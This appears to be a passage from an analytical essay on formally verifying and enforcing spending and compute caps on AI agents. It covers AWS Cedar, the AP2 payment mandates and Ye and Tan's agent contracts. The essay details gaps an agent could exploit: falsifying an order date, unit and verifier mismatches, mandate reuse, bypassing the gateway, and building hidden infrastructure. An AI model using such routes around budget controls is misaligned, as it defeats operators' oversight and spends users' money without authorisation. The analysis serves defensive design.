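Cedar Analysis, the formal part, translates policies into logic and looks for mistakes. In one of AWS's examples, a rule permits refunds below $100 for gold customers, while another forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. Together, they block every refund for gold customers. The software can also compare an old set of policies with a new one. In another AWS example, an administrator narrows an exception for limited-edition products so that it applies only to orders above 200 units. The added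 condition makes the policy look stricter, but the gateway would now allow a bulk discount on 73 units of a limited-edition product. Citigroup needed a comparison like this in 2021, when it meant to remove redundant checks from its router and accidentally disabled others.

A policy can pass these proofs without matching what its author wanted. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* has an example in which refunds "are limited to $500 or less," but the rule tests for an amount below 500, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500. The rule permits some refunds, refuses others, and conflicts with nothing, so the checks AWS describes would find nothing to flag. A person would have to notice the mismatch, or write a second version of the rule and compare the two.

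AWS also lets administrators describe rules in English. A language model translates them into Cedar, and the analysis helps correct the translation. AWS reports that this feedback significantly improves accuracy but gives no figures.

A more basic limitation is that Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests. AWS left loops and stateful operations out of the language to keep policies fast to evaluate and easy to analyse. A rule against refunds of $500 or more therefore permits twenty refunds of $499, totalling $9,980. To enforce a cumulative cap, the operator would need another component to keep the running total and supply it to the policy. The proof would then depend on that total being up to date, which is hard to ensure when several gateways accept requests at once.

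The total would also have to come from somewhere the agent cannot write to. AWS distinguishes between information from a signed login token, such as a customer's tier, and a tool's inputs, which come from the language model. But in one AWS example, a rule that forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date reads that date from the tool's inputs. An agent that supplied a recent date for an old order would pass the check, unless the refund tool looked up the real date itself.

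At run time, the gateway applies the policies to every call that passes through it. The operator must make sure that the agent can reach the tools only through the gateway, and that a call to refund $40 does refund $40.

### Signed spending mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers purchases that an agent makes while its user is away. Google announced this open protocol in September 2025, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry group, is now developing it into a standard. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a potential attacker and requires the other parties to check its payments with deterministic code, not a language model.

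The user first signs an open mandate, a digital document that states the conditions for a purchase, such as the permitted sellers and the maximum price. When the agent finds something suitable, it signs a closed mandate for that payment and presents both mandates. The company that supplies the payment credential, such as card details, checks the signatures and the conditions before releasing the credential.

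The signatures are evidence that the user approved the conditions and that nobody has altered them since, but they cannot show how much the agent has already spent. For repeated purchases, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines a budget condition that caps the sum of the new payment and all earlier payments under the mandate. The verifier therefore has to keep a running total of approved payments.

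This is the cap from the formal definition, applied to a single agent with money as the resource. AP2 specifies it in prose and examples, which leave open several questions that a formal model would have to settle.

- **Units.** Payment amounts are whole numbers of cents, so $199 is 19900. The budget is a "number," and the example is 1000.00 US dollars. A verifier that compared the two directly would reject a $199 payment under a $1,000 budget. The opposite mistake is worse. If an app writes the $1,000 budget as 100000 cents and the verifier reads dollars, the agent can spend $100,000. The condition for a single payment is inconsistent too: its definition requires whole cents, but its example has a maximum of 100.50.
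- **Number of payments.** A mandate may allow a maximum number of payments, and the condition holds if this maximum is at least the number of "current occurrences." If that number leaves out the payment under review, a maximum of 12 allows a thirteenth payment.
- **Several verifiers.** A mandate can list more than one payment method, such as a card and a bank transfer service. If two companies supply them and each counts only its own payments, a $1,000 budget allows $2,000 of spending.

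An agent could also reuse a mandate. After presenting an open mandate, the agent must not present another unless it receives a rejection. This rule is meant to stop one approval from being used for several purchases, but it relies on compliance by the agent, which AP2 does not trust. A company that wants a guarantee should record each mandate it accepts and refuse to accept it again.

The current version of AP2 does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so the protocol does not yet extend the cap to delegates. The specification also includes no measurements of how well the checks work in practice.

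### Budgets for groups of agents

Ye and Tan's agent contract lists seven items: the inputs, the outputs, the skills the agent may use, its resource budgets, its time limit, the success criteria and the stopping conditions. An agent can delegate by writing contracts for other agents, but the budgets it hands out must fit within its own.

Ye and Tan enforce budgets in two ways. The prompt states the agent's remaining budget, and an outside monitor stops the agent if it exceeds that budget. The prompt alone is unreliable. Ye and Tan cite earlier work on TALE, a method for giving models token budgets, which found that models often exceed tight budgets stated in the prompt. The monitor works even if the agent ignores the prompt, but it acts only between calls.

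In the largest experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it. The pair attempted each problem twice, once under a contract and once without one.

| | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit | None | 50,000 |
| Maximum rounds of revision | 6 | 3 |
| Average tokens used | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Variance of tokens used | 5.29 billion | 10.1 million |
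| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

Ye and Tan report this as a 90% reduction in tokens, but the token limit cannot have caused it. With 70 runs and a variance of 10.1 million, no run under a contract can have used more than about 30,000 tokens, so none reached the 50,000-token limit. The reduction must have come from the other differences, such as the lower limit on rounds and the reminders about the budget. The agents under contracts also solved about five fewer problems. This difference is not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out that the contracts made the agents less successful.

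A second experiment tested delegation, with three agents researching and writing about 50 topics. Ye and Tan define their conservation law as total consumption staying within the total budget, and they report no violations. However, their results report the sum of the allowances rather than total consumption. One agent with an allowance of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it.

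Agents can together exceed the total budget even when their allowances and the reserve add up to it. Suppose the budget is 100,000 tokens, with 15,000 in reserve, 40,000 allotted to one agent and 45,000 to the other two combined. If the first agent uses 56,000 tokens and the other two use their full allowances, the three consume 101,000. Proving the law as defined would require the monitor to reserve, before each call, the most tokens that call could use.

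The other two experiments were about quality. On 50 logic puzzles, agents with no extended reasoning and a 30-second limit solved 70%, while those with moderate reasoning and a 90-second limit solved 86%. In 24 crisis communication tasks, contracts reduced token use by 23%. One agent without a contract got stuck evaluating its own work and never submitted it, while the agent with a contract finished.

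Ye and Tan call their framework formal because they define its parts mathematically, but they prove no theorems about it and leave verification to future work. A model checker would immediately find a conflict between two of their rules. One lets an agent use exactly its budget, but the other marks the contract as violated as soon as use equals the budget. An agent that completes its task with its last token therefore meets the conditions for both "fulfilled" and "violated," although every contract is supposed to reach exactly one final state.

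| System | Proved | Enforced at run time | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, Cedar policies | Facts about the policies, such as whether a new version permits more | Each tool call that passes through the gateway | No figures given |
| AP2, spending mandates | Nothing about the cap; signatures authenticate the user's conditions | Conditions on each payment, including the budget | No figures given |
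| Ye and Tan, agent contracts | Nothing yet | Budgets and time limits, between calls | Token use and task success in four experiments |

None of the three includes a proof of the full cap, though AWS has the formal tools, AP2 has the running total, and Ye and Tan have the rule for delegation. A proof combining them seems easily achievable with current methods, because the gateway's logic is no more complicated than a broker's credit check.

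### Is the world too complicated to model?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI mostly address goals more ambitious than spending caps. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he adds, a prover would need accurate data about the initial state of the world, which would be very hard to get. He therefore doubts that proofs can give strong guarantees about AI systems that act in the real world.

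Steve Omohundro, who has proposed provably safe systems with the physicist Max Tegmark, replied in the comments on Dickson's post. He argued that the known laws of physics already cover everyday conditions and that engineers have precise models of materials, fluids and circuits, with design rules for safe systems. He also argued that a verifier does not have to handle any system it is given, because engineers can design systems whose safety can be proved.

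Other commenters accepted parts of this but doubted that it was enough. One pointed out that engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and often rely on measurements because nobody can derive the behaviour from basic physics. Another gave an example that doesn't involve physics. A proof can show that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but not that it never sends a series of harmless-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database. That proof would need a model of every system the program might contact.

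The database example seems to me the more serious difficulty of the two, since better physics would not help with it. 

Formal verification applies only partly to spending and compute caps. A verifier can prove that a gateway's total stays below *B* without any information about other people's databases. But whether the agent can bypass the gateway depends on everything the agent can reach, so a model of the gateway alone cannot establish that no such route exists.

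In reply to a further question, Omohundro said he was focused on protecting infrastructure, including the hardware on which AI runs, and that provable protections for this hardware would allow "hard controls on the compute available to AIs." The meter and the gateway would then be in the chips themselves, which would remove many of the ways around a cap enforced in software. But the verifier would need a model of how someone might tamper with a chip, so Dickson's objection about physical models still partly applies.

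*Formal Verification is Overrated*, another FAR.AI talk, supports using AI to build formally verified software, but not as a substitute for other safety work. It argues that developers who gave up generally capable AI for verified tools alone would be uncompetitive. *Provably Safe AI* would address competition with a law against building artificial general intelligence without at least quantitative safety bounds. Such a law does not seem close, since Ammann judges that a gatekeeper consensus has become less likely.

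Hardware controls would also have to cover every relevant chip. One commenter objected that an AI system could build its own hidden infrastructure, outside any verified limit. Omohundro agreed that this problem was potentially huge and said that his long-term designs require all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure. In the meantime, he suggested networks of sensors that provably transmit nothing unless they detect a specified situation, so that rival countries could accept them under a treaty. He said he did not yet understand the dynamics of such an arrangement very well.
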